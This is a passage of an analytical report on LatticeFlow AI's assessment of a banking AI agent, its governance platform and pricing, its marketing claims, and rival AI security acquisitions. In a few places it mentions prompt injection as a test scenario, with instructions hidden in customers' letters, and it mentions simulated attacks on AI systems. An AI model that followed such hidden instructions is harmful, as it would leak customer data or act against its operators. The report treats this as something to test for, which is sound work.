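1. Microsoft's return on equity is 38.8%.
2. ABB's is 28.6%.
3. Microsoft's is higher.

Suppose the agent replies that the figures are 38.8% and 26.8%. The reply supports the first claim and implies the third, but gets the second wrong, so it covers two of the three claims. The software can also do the reverse and check each claim in the reply against the correct answer, in which case one of the reply's two claims passes. It can also compare the reply with the documents the agent retrieved, which would show whether the agent made up the 26.8% or copied it from a faulty fact sheet.

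This is considerably better than checking whether an answer looks similar to the right one, since swapping two digits barely changes the text but can make the answer wrong. The weak point is the software that decides whether one statement supports another. LatticeFlow AI does not identify this software in the report or say how often it is wrong.

The report gives four ratings, two for testing and monitoring and two for explainability, and all four are "comply". In the report, this means that the agent enables a bank to comply with FINMA's guidance, not that a bank using the agent complies. LatticeFlow AI states that the report is not a certification.

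The report sets no pass marks, because the right threshold depends on each bank's appetite for risk and its other safeguards. That is reasonable, since an agent that gets 94% of facts right might be acceptable if an adviser checks every email, but not if the emails go straight to customers. More surprisingly, the report also contains no test scores, so a bank can't apply a threshold of its own. The bank knows that LatticeFlow AI was satisfied, but not whether the agent got 94% or 80% of the facts right.

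The assessment also did not cover banks' own data or their wider governance, including the AI inventory that FINMA's supervisors look for. LatticeFlow AI tells banks to repeat the performance tests on their own documents. The report is therefore most useful as a plan for a bank's own assessment, which is one of the two aims LatticeFlow AI gives for it.

### When the system or the test changes

LatticeFlow AI tested one version of Unique AI's platform, v2025.52-f0dafa, which was probably built in the last week of 2025. Unique AI may have changed the language model, the search software or the instructions since then, and any of these changes could affect the results.

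Apertus shows how much an update can matter. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Josef Kruckenberg of the Zurich digital agency Liip says that version 1.5 follows instructions better and is more likely to decline when it lacks information, but still lags behind commercial models on faithfulness, or how fully the sources support an answer. Liip considers faithfulness the most important measure and had not yet used Apertus in client projects. An assessment of the original version would not cover the improvements. Liip also could not have learned about the faithfulness problem from a label such as "compliant".

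The company's answer is to automate the tests and rerun them after each change. The wealth manager's trial supports this approach, because engineers kept improving the assistant while the team was assessing it. But if a system's score falls from 92% to 90% on a fresh set of 400 questions, the drop could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points. A bank would need more questions, or the same questions each time, to detect a decline that small. If the vendor improves the test between runs, as the COMPL-AI partners did, the bank also has to rerun the old system on the new test for a fair comparison.

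### Who interprets the results

LatticeFlow AI decides what a rule means in technical terms, sells the tests and judges the results. This gives it a reason to prefer interpretations that its software can test, and to avoid disappointing suppliers who want a favourable report. It calls the Unique AI assessment independent, but has also described it as a "joint initiative" (LatticeFlow AI, 2026), and Unique AI says the two companies developed the method together. The report does not disclose who paid for it.

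None of this shows that the ratings are wrong. LatticeFlow AI used the same access as an ordinary customer, which made it harder for Unique AI to supply a specially prepared system, and the report is open about its limits. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to standards that others have written, and regulators can punish them for poor work. LatticeFlow AI, by contrast, helped write the method it applied here.

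Outsiders can check COMPL-AI by downloading the code and running it on the same models, but they can't check the Unique AI report this way because it leaves out the full set of questions and the agent's answers. A bank considering the agent should ask for both, along with the score for each of the seven tasks.

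## What the combined product became

Unique AI brought its own agent to LatticeFlow AI for testing. With the platform it announced in July 2026, LatticeFlow AI aims to find AI systems as well as test them. The platform's five components are Atlas, Discover, Evaluate, Secure and Govern. LatticeFlow AI has documented the testing in detail, down to the commands a user types, but has published very little about how Discover works or who uses it.

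### How the parts should fit together

The design that LatticeFlow AI described in January works roughly like this:

1. A scanner inside the customer's network finds an AI system.
2. The software adds the system to the inventory, along with its data sources and connections.
3. A person or a program chooses tests for it.
4. The tests run inside the network, near the system.
5. The results go to a central online service, where managers can compare them with results for other systems.

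Discover covers the first two steps and helps with the third. According to LatticeFlow AI's *One Evaluation System for Your Entire AI Portfolio*, Discover gives the testing software "the system context it needs". For example, if a scan shows that a chatbot can read a claims database, the insurer should test whether the chatbot leaks claimants' details.

Atlas supplies the tests, Evaluate runs them and Secure adds simulated attacks. Govern turns the results into risk ratings, as LatticeFlow AI's *Monitor risk and compliance and make critical decisions* explains. Govern can rerun tests on a schedule or after a change, and send the ratings to the software where a company already keeps its risk records.

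Customers who want to host the platform themselves can run it as a virtual appliance, a ready-made virtual machine, on their own servers or in their own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. LatticeFlow AI's installation guide *Deploy on AWS* tells them to put one appliance in each Amazon region where they have "scan targets". That phrase suits a network scanner much better than a testing tool, which connects to a model at an address someone has entered, and it may come from AI Sonar's own instructions. If so, it is the best public sign that LatticeFlow AI has built the scanner into its platform, but the evidence is weak because the guide never describes a scan.

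### What has to leave the network

The appliance does not work until the customer registers it. According to LatticeFlow AI's *Register the Appliance*, an administrator copies an ID from the appliance into the company's cloud Console, generates a licence key there and pastes the key into the appliance. On Amazon, the customer also gives LatticeFlow AI the appliance's IP address so that the appliance can communicate with the company's servers. Registration does not reveal which AI systems the customer has.

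Inventory entries and test results could stay inside the customer's network. The appliance has its own web interface, and LatticeFlow AI promises on-premises customers that "All data stays within your environment." That promise seems to conflict with the January plan for central governance through SaaS, which requires at least some results to leave the network. Perhaps customers can choose between keeping everything inside and sending out summaries, but LatticeFlow AI does not explain this in its public documents.

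It also doesn't specify what the Console collects when it diagnoses a faulty appliance, a function that LatticeFlow AI's *Deployment* mentions only in passing. Diagnostic logs often contain machine names and addresses, and sometimes fragments of the data that caused an error.

Data can also leak, less obviously, through the judge, a second language model that marks the answers in many of the tests. The appliance needs only four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, which is too little to run a capable language model at a useful speed, so the judge will normally run somewhere else. In LatticeFlow AI's *Quickstart*, the judge is a model that OpenAI hosts. An insurer that copied this setup would send OpenAI its test questions and answers, including parts of customers' letters if it had taken the questions from them. The insurer could avoid this by hosting a judge itself.

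The same example uses one model as both the judge and the system under test. This is convenient for a first try, but a model's scores for its own answers are poor evidence of safety.

A careful customer could probably make the arrangement private, but the label "fully private" doesn't guarantee it. LatticeFlow AI's *Privacy Policy* leaves data handling to each product's terms and conditions, which a customer should read before relying on the label. The customer could also record the appliance's outgoing connections during a trial.

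### SaaS or on-premises

The table compares the two versions, mostly from LatticeFlow AI's own descriptions.

| | SaaS | Managed on-premises or private cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | LatticeFlow AI | The customer, with upgrades through the Console |
| AI systems within reach | Those with public endpoints | Those with private endpoints too |
| Where the data stay | With LatticeFlow AI | With the customer, subject to the doubts above |
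| Work to set up | Almost none | Installing, networking and registering each appliance |
| Main assurance | SOC 2 Type 2 audit | The customer's control of its own network |

The SaaS version is a poor fit for shadow AI on internal servers. It could not reach the claims team's model at 10.4.7.23, a private address, unless the insurer opened the server to the internet, which would increase the insurer's risk. The SaaS version suits a company that wants to test a public chatbot without maintaining another machine.

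In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. This is useful evidence that LatticeFlow AI handles data carefully, but customers still have to trust it with the data. Several organisations can also share one copy of the platform, with their data "logically separated", according to LatticeFlow AI's *Multi-tenancy Control Plane*. This means that software rules, rather than separate machines, keep their data apart. Many online services work this way. A bank would probably want to know whether LatticeFlow AI's own SaaS does, but the company does not state this.

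### One system from scan to report

Suppose the insurer installs the appliance and scans the address range that includes the claims team's server. The login works, and the scanner finds the model and its connection to the claims database. So far, staff have only had to supply addresses and passwords.

The model then needs a record, which LatticeFlow AI calls an AI app, to hold its tests. In the company's *AI Apps*, the user writes this record. Discover may fill in some of it, but the public instructions do not include that step. The record's risk profile has seven fields covering who can use the system, how independently it acts, how sensitive its data are, what actions it can take, whether it reads material from outsiders, how important its decisions are and how vulnerable its users are.

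Each field has a default, and two of them would be badly wrong here. The insurer's model reads personal letters, some with medical details, from strangers who could hide instructions in them, but the defaults would describe its input as "internal business data" from a "curated internal knowledge base". According to LatticeFlow AI, the profile does not affect how the software evaluates the system, so a wrong default would not change the test scores. It could, however, mislead anyone who relied on the record to judge the system's risks.

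To correct the profile, someone has to ask the claims team what the model is for. The record also has no field for an owner or for a legal risk class. Staff could put both in the description or in a tag, but the software doesn't require it. The legal class is the hardest part to automate because it depends so much on what the model is used for. A model that only summarises letters about car repairs is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the same model on the same server probably would be if actuaries used it to price life insurance. A lawyer or compliance officer has to decide the legal class, and the manager who becomes the owner has to accept the job.

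The user then picks a package of tests from AI Atlas or describes the goal to lf-agent, an AI agent that chooses and runs tests. One package checks for harmful content, with 22 tasks and about 1,200 samples. It would not be very useful to the insurer, because the claims team's model is more likely to leave out an important fact or follow an instruction hidden in a letter than to produce hate speech. The software can also generate test data from the insurer's documents, although LatticeFlow AI says people usually still need to do some checking.

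The platform's server runs the tests and stores the evidence. According to LatticeFlow AI's *Core Concepts*, this includes the model's recorded conversation for each sample. If a manager later doubts a score, an engineer can read the exact answers behind it. This is an advantage over a bare rating, but it also means the evidence can be as sensitive as the letters.

Finally, the software turns the scores into a risk level. LatticeFlow AI's *Risk Policies*, which the company still labelled a preview in July 2026, gives this example of a formula:

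risk = impact × (1 − safety score)

The safety score runs from 0 to 1. The insurer sets the impact, from 0 to 10. Risk is low up to 2, medium from 2 to 4, high from 4 to 9 and critical above 9.

Suppose the claims team's model scores 0.95 on two tests and 0.30 on a third, which checks whether it resists instructions hidden in letters. The insurer also has to choose whether to base the overall risk on the average of the three results or on the worst of them.

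| Impact set by the insurer | Average of the three | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 (low) | 2.8 (medium) |
| 8 | 2.1 (medium) | 5.6 (high) |

The same test results can therefore be rated low, medium or high. LatticeFlow AI advises using the worst result when one failure should raise the overall level, which seems right for this model. A "critical" rating is very hard to reach under this formula, because even with the impact at 10, the safety score would have to fall below 0.10. Customers can write other formulas, and probably should for a system that handles medical details.

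The guide's sample output shows a risk of 7.50 for a policy with an impact of 7, although the formula can give that policy a risk of at most 7. The number is most likely left over from an earlier draft, but a customer should still check a few ratings by hand before showing them to the board.

### What became of AI Sonar

LatticeFlow AI has delivered a fair amount of what it promised in January, mainly in testing. The table compares the main promises with what was public by early December 2026.

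| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| AI Sonar keeps its own name | Discover is the name on the platform; no separate AI Sonar offer on LatticeFlow AI's product pages |
| Dublin becomes a research and development office | The website lists a Dublin postal address, but not among its offices |
| Mansfield leads engineering | No confirmation on the product pages or in the July announcement |
| Discovery and testing join in one product | Announced in July |
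| A live inventory across cloud and on-premises systems | Advertised, without a published method or accuracy figures |
| Each inventory entry links to test evidence | Advertised, but the public instructions don't explain how |
| Monitoring continues after the first assessment | Scheduled retests advertised; risk levels in preview in July |

The promise about the name has probably lapsed. LatticeFlow AI's *AI Risk Management Use Cases* still calls AI Sonar "the Leading AI Discovery Platform", but only in a link to news of the acquisition. The company may still sell AI Sonar under that name to existing customers or to software vendors, who don't need a public product page. For new customers, though, the product is now called Discover.

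Even Discover is hard to find. In November 2026 the menu on LatticeFlow AI's website listed Atlas, Evaluate and Govern, but not Discover or Secure. The web address for Discover leads to the company's general platform page, while Evaluate and Govern have their own pages. In July, the contents list beside *Solver*, a page of the company's public documentation, had no chapter on discovery. The company has since rearranged its documentation, and may give customers instructions that it does not publish.

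There is less evidence about the Dublin team. LatticeFlow AI lists offices in Zurich, San Francisco and Sofia, then an address in Blackrock, a Dublin suburb, under the heading "IE POST/MAIL". This makes a conventional Dublin office less likely, but it doesn't show that the engineers have left. They may work from home or from a shared building.

No named customer publicly uses the discovery part. *LatticeFlow AI Launches a Single Platform to Control AI Risk* names the German business software company SAP, the Swiss energy company Axpo, and Unique AI as users of the platform, but does not connect any of them with Discover. Holger Harms of the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom comes closest to an endorsement there. He argues that organisations must continuously discover where they use AI, but doesn't claim that Swisscom uses LatticeFlow AI's software to do this.

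The company's list of eight uses for its products also gives no customer example for discovery, though it gives one for three of the other uses. Berry, whose February article promotes the combination of AI Sonar and AI GO!, also offers the Unique AI assessment as customer proof, but that was purely a test. Large companies may not want to advertise that they had lost track of their AI, so the lack of examples doesn't mean that Discover has no customers. But after more than ten months, it would be reasonable to expect one public example.

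### How LatticeFlow AI sells it

LatticeFlow AI's main sales channels also focus on testing. In March 2026 it put its platform on the SAP Store, where SAP's customers buy add-ons. TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Partners with SAP to Enable Enterprise AI Risk Control* (2026) describes technical evaluations and continuous monitoring, but not discovery. SAP's *Measure and manage AI risk across the entire AI lifecycle*, which still uses the name AI GO, doesn't list discovery as a feature either.

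In that listing, the standard edition costs a one-time €99,000 and covers three AI systems. The professional edition costs €180,000 a year for ten, or €18,000 per system. At that rate, a company that discovered 500 agents would pay €9 million a year to test them all. A large customer would surely negotiate a discount, and many agents could share a test. Still, a customer will have to decide which of the systems it finds are worth testing, and to do that it needs to know what each one is for.

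LatticeFlow AI launched the AI Risk Center, a managed service, on 24 September 2026. *LatticeFlow AI Introduces the First AI Governance Managed Service* (2026) describes it as a combination of the platform and expert help. Under the terms in LatticeFlow AI's *Continuous AI Risk Control. Delivered as a Service*, the company's staff run the assessments, interpret the scores and meet the customer in each cycle. The customer pays per system and decides which systems to include, which frameworks and thresholds to apply, how often to test and how to fix problems.

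This division of work is sensible, but it leaves the shadow AI problem with the customer, who can't list a system it doesn't know about. The terms also affect privacy. LatticeFlow AI offers to generate synthetic data where real data "cannot leave your environment", which implies that some other customers' real data does leave theirs.

### The Gartner claim

On 17 June 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) announced its "recognition" in the first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms from Gartner, an American research firm. Magic Quadrants are charts that place the vendors in a market as leaders, challengers, visionaries or niche players. The company did not name a quadrant.

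LatticeFlow AI's *Download the Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ shaping AI governance decisions* uses weaker wording: the company is "mentioned in" the report, again without a position. Gartner often names vendors in the text but leaves them off the chart, and a company on the chart would normally advertise its quadrant. Gartner therefore most likely named LatticeFlow AI only in the text, though the company's pages don't confirm this.

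The claim also became stronger between June and July. In June, Tsankov said that LatticeFlow AI had "pioneered this direction" and that the company believed the recognition reflected this. In July, the company wrote that Gartner's report recognises it as "the pioneering vendor" moving the market towards evidence-based governance, but did not quote Gartner in support. Unless Gartner wrote something similar, LatticeFlow AI presented its chief executive's opinion as Gartner's finding. A mention by Gartner still has some value for a small vendor, but buyers should not treat it as a rating.

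### Twenty frameworks or forty

LatticeFlow AI said in June that AI Atlas covered more than 20 governance frameworks. Four weeks later, it used almost the same sentence but raised the number to more than 40, which it also uses for the AI Risk Center. The product page still lists "20+ customizable governance frameworks" and more than 100 ready-to-run evaluations.

The June and July figures describe the same registry. The product page may count only the frameworks that customers can customise, but its number is probably out of date. The company may have doubled the registry in a month, or it may have started counting differently. Its website menu has separate entries for Articles 15 and 50 of the EU AI Act and for two OWASP lists, so six entries come from four publishers. A customer should look up the rule it has to follow and check which of the rule's requirements have tests.

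## Comparable acquisitions and competing products

LatticeFlow AI was one of several companies that bought AI testing, security or monitoring technology in 2025 and 2026. Most of the other buyers were much larger companies that already sold security or monitoring software and bought startups for their AI expertise. LatticeFlow AI already had expertise in AI testing and bought a tool for searching customers' networks.

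### Who bought what

The table lists five of these deals, with LatticeFlow AI's own for comparison. The other four buyers are all public companies.

| Buyer and its main business | Company bought | Announced | Price | Capability bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5, application delivery and security | CalypsoAI | 11 September 2025 | $180m | Attack testing, filters for AI in use |
| Check Point, cybersecurity | Lakera | 16 September 2025 | About $190m net cash | Attack testing, filters for AI in use |
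| LatticeFlow AI, AI testing | AI Sonar | 21 January 2026 | Not disclosed | AI discovery |
| Varonis, data security | AllTrue.ai | 3 February 2026 | $150m, according to the press | AI discovery, attack testing, compliance reports |
| Check Point, cybersecurity | Cyata | 12 February 2026 | Not disclosed | Discovery of AI agents |
| Dynatrace, software monitoring | Arize | 13 August 2026 | $915m | Evaluation and monitoring of AI applications |

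CalypsoAI, which has major operations in Dublin, tests AI systems with more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month and produces a risk score, according to F5. Its software also filters a model's inputs and outputs to stop attacks and leaks. The $180 million price was more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025), but small for a buyer with quarterly revenue of $780 million. F5 expected no material effect on its results. By late October, SiliconANGLE (2025) was describing the purchase as done.

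Lakera sells a similar pair of products. Check Point acquired it and planned to build its global centre for AI security around it (Check Point, 2025). One of Lakera's two head offices is in Zurich, where LatticeFlow AI is based. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gave an estimated price of $300 million, but Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in net cash. Net cash excludes any payment in shares and subtracts the cash Lakera held, so CTech's estimate may have included more than cash, but Check Point's own figure is safer to use.

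Dynatrace made by far the largest purchase, agreeing in August to buy Arize for $915 million (Dynatrace, 2026). *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported on 2 October that the deal was complete. Dynatrace sells observability software, which tracks the performance of a company's applications and servers. Arize's tools do this for AI, and also help developers detect hallucinations and measure the quality of a system's answers. Arize is probably the closest of the five to LatticeFlow AI's testing business, since CalypsoAI and Lakera concentrate on attacks.

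Discovery was a main asset in two of the deals. Varonis (2026) lists it first among AllTrue.ai's six functions, ahead of attack testing and compliance reports. Varonis did not publish the price, but its representative pointed to a Wall Street Journal report of $150 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Varonis Acquisition of AllTrue.ai Valued at $150 Million*. In its first-quarter accounts, Varonis (2026) reports paying $113.6 million in cash for all acquisitions, net of cash acquired. If the Journal was right, the remaining $36 million or more must have been shares, later payments or AllTrue.ai's own cash.

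Check Point's purchase of Cyata is the deal most focused on discovery. Cyata's software finds AI agents on employees' devices and in online services, and shows how each agent is set up and what risks it poses. Check Point announced the deal on the same day as its purchases of Cyclops, which finds assets of every kind across cloud and on-premises systems, and Rotate. SecurityWeek cites a press report that the three companies cost about $150 million in total, including $85 million for Cyclops. That leaves about $65 million for Cyata and Rotate together.

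These prices are a poor guide to what AI Sonar was worth. The other companies were startups sold whole, while AI Sonar was a subsidiary of CloudSphere, an infrastructure software company. The buyer of a startup normally gets all of the startup's code, contracts and staff, but LatticeFlow AI got only what CloudSphere had put into AI Sonar.

The purchase was also a bigger risk for LatticeFlow AI than CalypsoAI was for F5. F5 could write off CalypsoAI with little effect on its finances. LatticeFlow AI's known funding is about $18 million, so it would struggle to pay for a second attempt if AI Sonar's scanner proved unsuitable.

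### Building, licensing or buying

A testing company that wants to offer discovery can write a scanner, use another company's or buy one. SandboxAQ, an American company, built its own by extending a scanner that looked for encryption in customers' systems to look for AI, according to Help Net Security's *SandboxAQ launches AI-SPM platform to expose shadow AI risks*. (AI-SPM stands for AI security posture management, which roughly means finding AI systems and checking them for weaknesses.) Extending the scanner made sense because SandboxAQ had already done most of the difficult work of getting into customers' systems. LatticeFlow AI had tools for testing models, but apparently no scanner to extend.

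In June 2025, IBM (2025) added AI discovery to Guardium AI Security, its product for protecting AI models and data, through a collaboration with AllTrue.ai. IBM did not disclose the terms. The arrangement shows the main risk of depending on another company's technology. Less than eight months later, Varonis, which also sells data security, bought AllTrue.ai. Varonis did not say in its announcement whether the collaboration would continue. Even if it does, IBM now relies on a competitor for part of its product, unless it has since replaced the technology.

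LatticeFlow AI would have faced the same danger if it had licensed AI Sonar from CloudSphere. Buying AI Sonar gave it control over what the scanner looks for and how the results reach its tests. For instance, a new AI program needs a new fingerprint, and the scanner's owner can decide which fingerprints to write first.

LatticeFlow AI also got engineers who already knew how to build a network scanner, a skill that has little to do with AI. Engineers learn much of it from unusual cases in customers' networks, and LatticeFlow AI's machine learning specialists would have had to learn it from the beginning.

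Buying AI Sonar also saved time. In January 2026, the EU's main deadline for high-risk AI was still August 2026, and LatticeFlow AI probably couldn't have built a scanner from scratch by then. It announced its combined platform in July. Varonis moved faster, launching Atlas, a product built on AllTrue.ai's technology, within three months of announcing the acquisition.

### What can go wrong after the purchase

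Overlapping code is probably a smaller problem for LatticeFlow AI than for Check Point, which bought two discovery products on one day. LatticeFlow AI's software tested AI systems, while AI Sonar's found them. Their records are more likely to overlap, because AI Sonar kept a catalogue of AI systems and LatticeFlow AI's testing software has a record for each system it tests. Unless the engineers merge these properly, a customer could have two entries for one chatbot, with test results attached to only one.

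Losing staff would be worse. Varonis's accounts give a rough idea of how much buyers pay for things other than software. In the quarter when it bought AllTrue.ai, its goodwill rose by about $82 million and its other intangible assets, such as acquired technology, by about $40 million. Goodwill is the part of a price that accountants can't assign to a particular asset, and under American rules it includes the value of the staff. So roughly two thirds of the combined increase was for the team, the expected benefits of combining the businesses and other things Varonis could not list separately.

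Dynatrace took steps to keep Arize's employees. About $815 million of the price was cash, and most of the other $100 million appears to be new share awards for them. TechTarget's *Dynatrace acquires Arize for AI agent development* gives Arize's headcount as 200, so the awards average about $500,000 per person, though senior people surely got much more. Both founders were to join Dynatrace, and one would continue to lead the team.

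LatticeFlow AI likewise gave Mansfield a senior job, but it disclosed no retention payments. As a small private company, it has less to offer than Dynatrace, whose employees can eventually sell their shares on the stock market. Losing three or four engineers who understand the scanner could do lasting damage, especially if nobody in Zurich or Sofia has worked on it.

Many large customers already own a discovery tool. A bank may use ServiceNow to list its servers, Microsoft to watch web traffic and Palo Alto Networks to check its cloud accounts. The bank would need a good reason to give another scanner the passwords to its machines. AI Sonar would have to find systems that these tools miss, which the bank could check in a trial, or connect to LatticeFlow AI's tests so well that the bank was willing to run it alongside them.

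### Whether it was the industry's first

Below the headline of its January announcement, LatticeFlow AI wrote that the acquisition "establishes" the company as the industry's first evidence-based AI governance solution. In the text, it wrote that it "will introduce" the first "end-to-end, evidence-based" solution that connects on-premises discovery and evaluation with SaaS governance and covers generative, agentic and traditional AI.

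The text is worded more carefully, but it describes a product that did not yet exist. A fair comparison should therefore include everything rivals had launched by July 2026, when LatticeFlow AI announced its platform. The table is based on the companies' own descriptions and on the assumption that Varonis kept AllTrue.ai's functions in Atlas.

| Product | Date | Where it looks for AI | What it tests | Rules and compliance |
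|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Guardium AI Security with watsonx.governance | June 2025 | Cloud, code repositories, embedded systems | Simulated attacks, quality of agents' answers | 12 frameworks, including the EU AI Act |
| SandboxAQ AQtive Guard | December 2025 | From cloud to code | Exploitable weaknesses, such as prompt injection | Governance frameworks and custom controls |
| Varonis Atlas | By April 2026 | The customer's "entire environment" | Simulated attacks, faulty settings | Ready-made audit reports |
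| LatticeFlow AI platform | July 2026 | Cloud and on-premises | Accuracy, robustness, simulated attacks | More than 40 frameworks, by its own count |

If "end-to-end" means joining discovery, testing and governance, LatticeFlow AI was not the first. IBM announced this combination thirteen months before LatticeFlow AI's launch. When IBM's software found an unlisted AI system, it could automatically start a review in watsonx.governance, IBM's governance product. IBM also made its "industry-first" claim before all the testing was connected to watsonx.governance, and planned to connect the rest by the end of 2025. Even a delay of several months would have left IBM ahead of LatticeFlow AI.

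SandboxAQ's launch is weaker counterevidence because its assessments focus on security, and a loan model that resists every attack can still be wrong about who will repay. Holistic AI, a British governance specialist, also combines an AI inventory with testing and is closer to LatticeFlow AI in purpose. But the date of IBM's announcement is enough to settle who came first.

The claim depends most on what "evidence-based" means. If it means using test results to govern AI, IBM's product qualifies, because it measures whether an agent's answers are relevant and faithful to their sources, among other things. If it means linking each requirement of a law to tests that a customer can run, LatticeFlow AI has a better case. IBM promised to help users "validate compliance standards" against its 12 frameworks, which could mean running tests or just filling in forms. But "evidence-based governance"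 is LatticeFlow AI's own phrase, and defining the category itself makes it easier for the company to be first in it.

The on-premises part narrows the claim further. None of the three rivals' announcements describes scanning for AI on a customer's own servers and sending the results to a central online service, although Varonis's "entire environment" could include those servers. LatticeFlow AI may have been first with that exact combination, but how well it works matters more to customers. When Check Point bought Lakera, it claimed only "one of the industry's first" end-to-end AI security products.

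### Specialists or large vendors

Large security companies are trying to acquire AI testing and discovery technology. CTech lists three more purchases of AI security startups besides Lakera: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex. These buyers have money and existing customers. Check Point, which bought Lakera, says it protects more than 100,000 organisations, and it ended 2025 with $4.3 billion in cash and securities. Lakera's price was more than ten times LatticeFlow AI's known funding.

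A large vendor can also add AI discovery to software that a customer has already approved and installed. The customer then doesn't need a new contract, security review or set of passwords, and may accept a mediocre tool for that reason, particularly if it costs nothing extra.

There is less evidence that customers are buying. When an analyst asked about AllTrue.ai on an earnings call, Varonis's managers reported strong interest but said it had not yet significantly affected recurring revenue, according to StockStory (2026). The call took place about three months after the purchase, which is too early to call the purchase a failure. The deals show what security companies expect customers to want, but those expectations could be wrong.

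The case for specialists is that governance involves different questions from security. A security team wants to know whether an attacker can make a chatbot leak data, while a bank's compliance officer also needs to know whether the chatbot states interest rates correctly and which rule applies to it. Gartner treated governance as a separate market when it published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms in June 2026, which LatticeFlow AI soon advertised. But Gartner's category is also open to large vendors, so its existence doesn't show that small ones will survive.

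Independence is another argument for using a specialist, but a limited one. In a passage that F5 quotes, Gartner advises companies to remain independent of any single AI model or hosting provider. That is a good reason not to rely on a cloud company to judge the models it hosts, but it doesn't favor LatticeFlow AI over F5, which can also test models from many providers. A specialist has a clearer advantage over a vendor that sells both the filters protecting a chatbot and the tests of those filters, as long as the specialist is willing to publish bad results.

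Dynatrace paid $915 million for Arize, which measures the quality of AI systems' answers, so large vendors evidently want that work too. The purchase is the strongest evidence against the idea that security companies would take over attack testing and leave accuracy to the specialists. The specialists are left mostly with translating laws into tests and the expert judgement that goes with it. IBM already sells ready-made sets of rules, including the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, but interpreting them for a particular system still takes expertise.

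The large vendors will probably win most of the market for discovery, because they already have access to customers' devices, web traffic and cloud accounts. The acquisition therefore puts LatticeFlow AI in the part of the business where it is weakest against them. Its best chance is with organisations such as Swiss banks that run many models on their own servers and want to keep the results there. Other customers could reasonably buy LatticeFlow AI's tests and keep using the discovery tools they already have.
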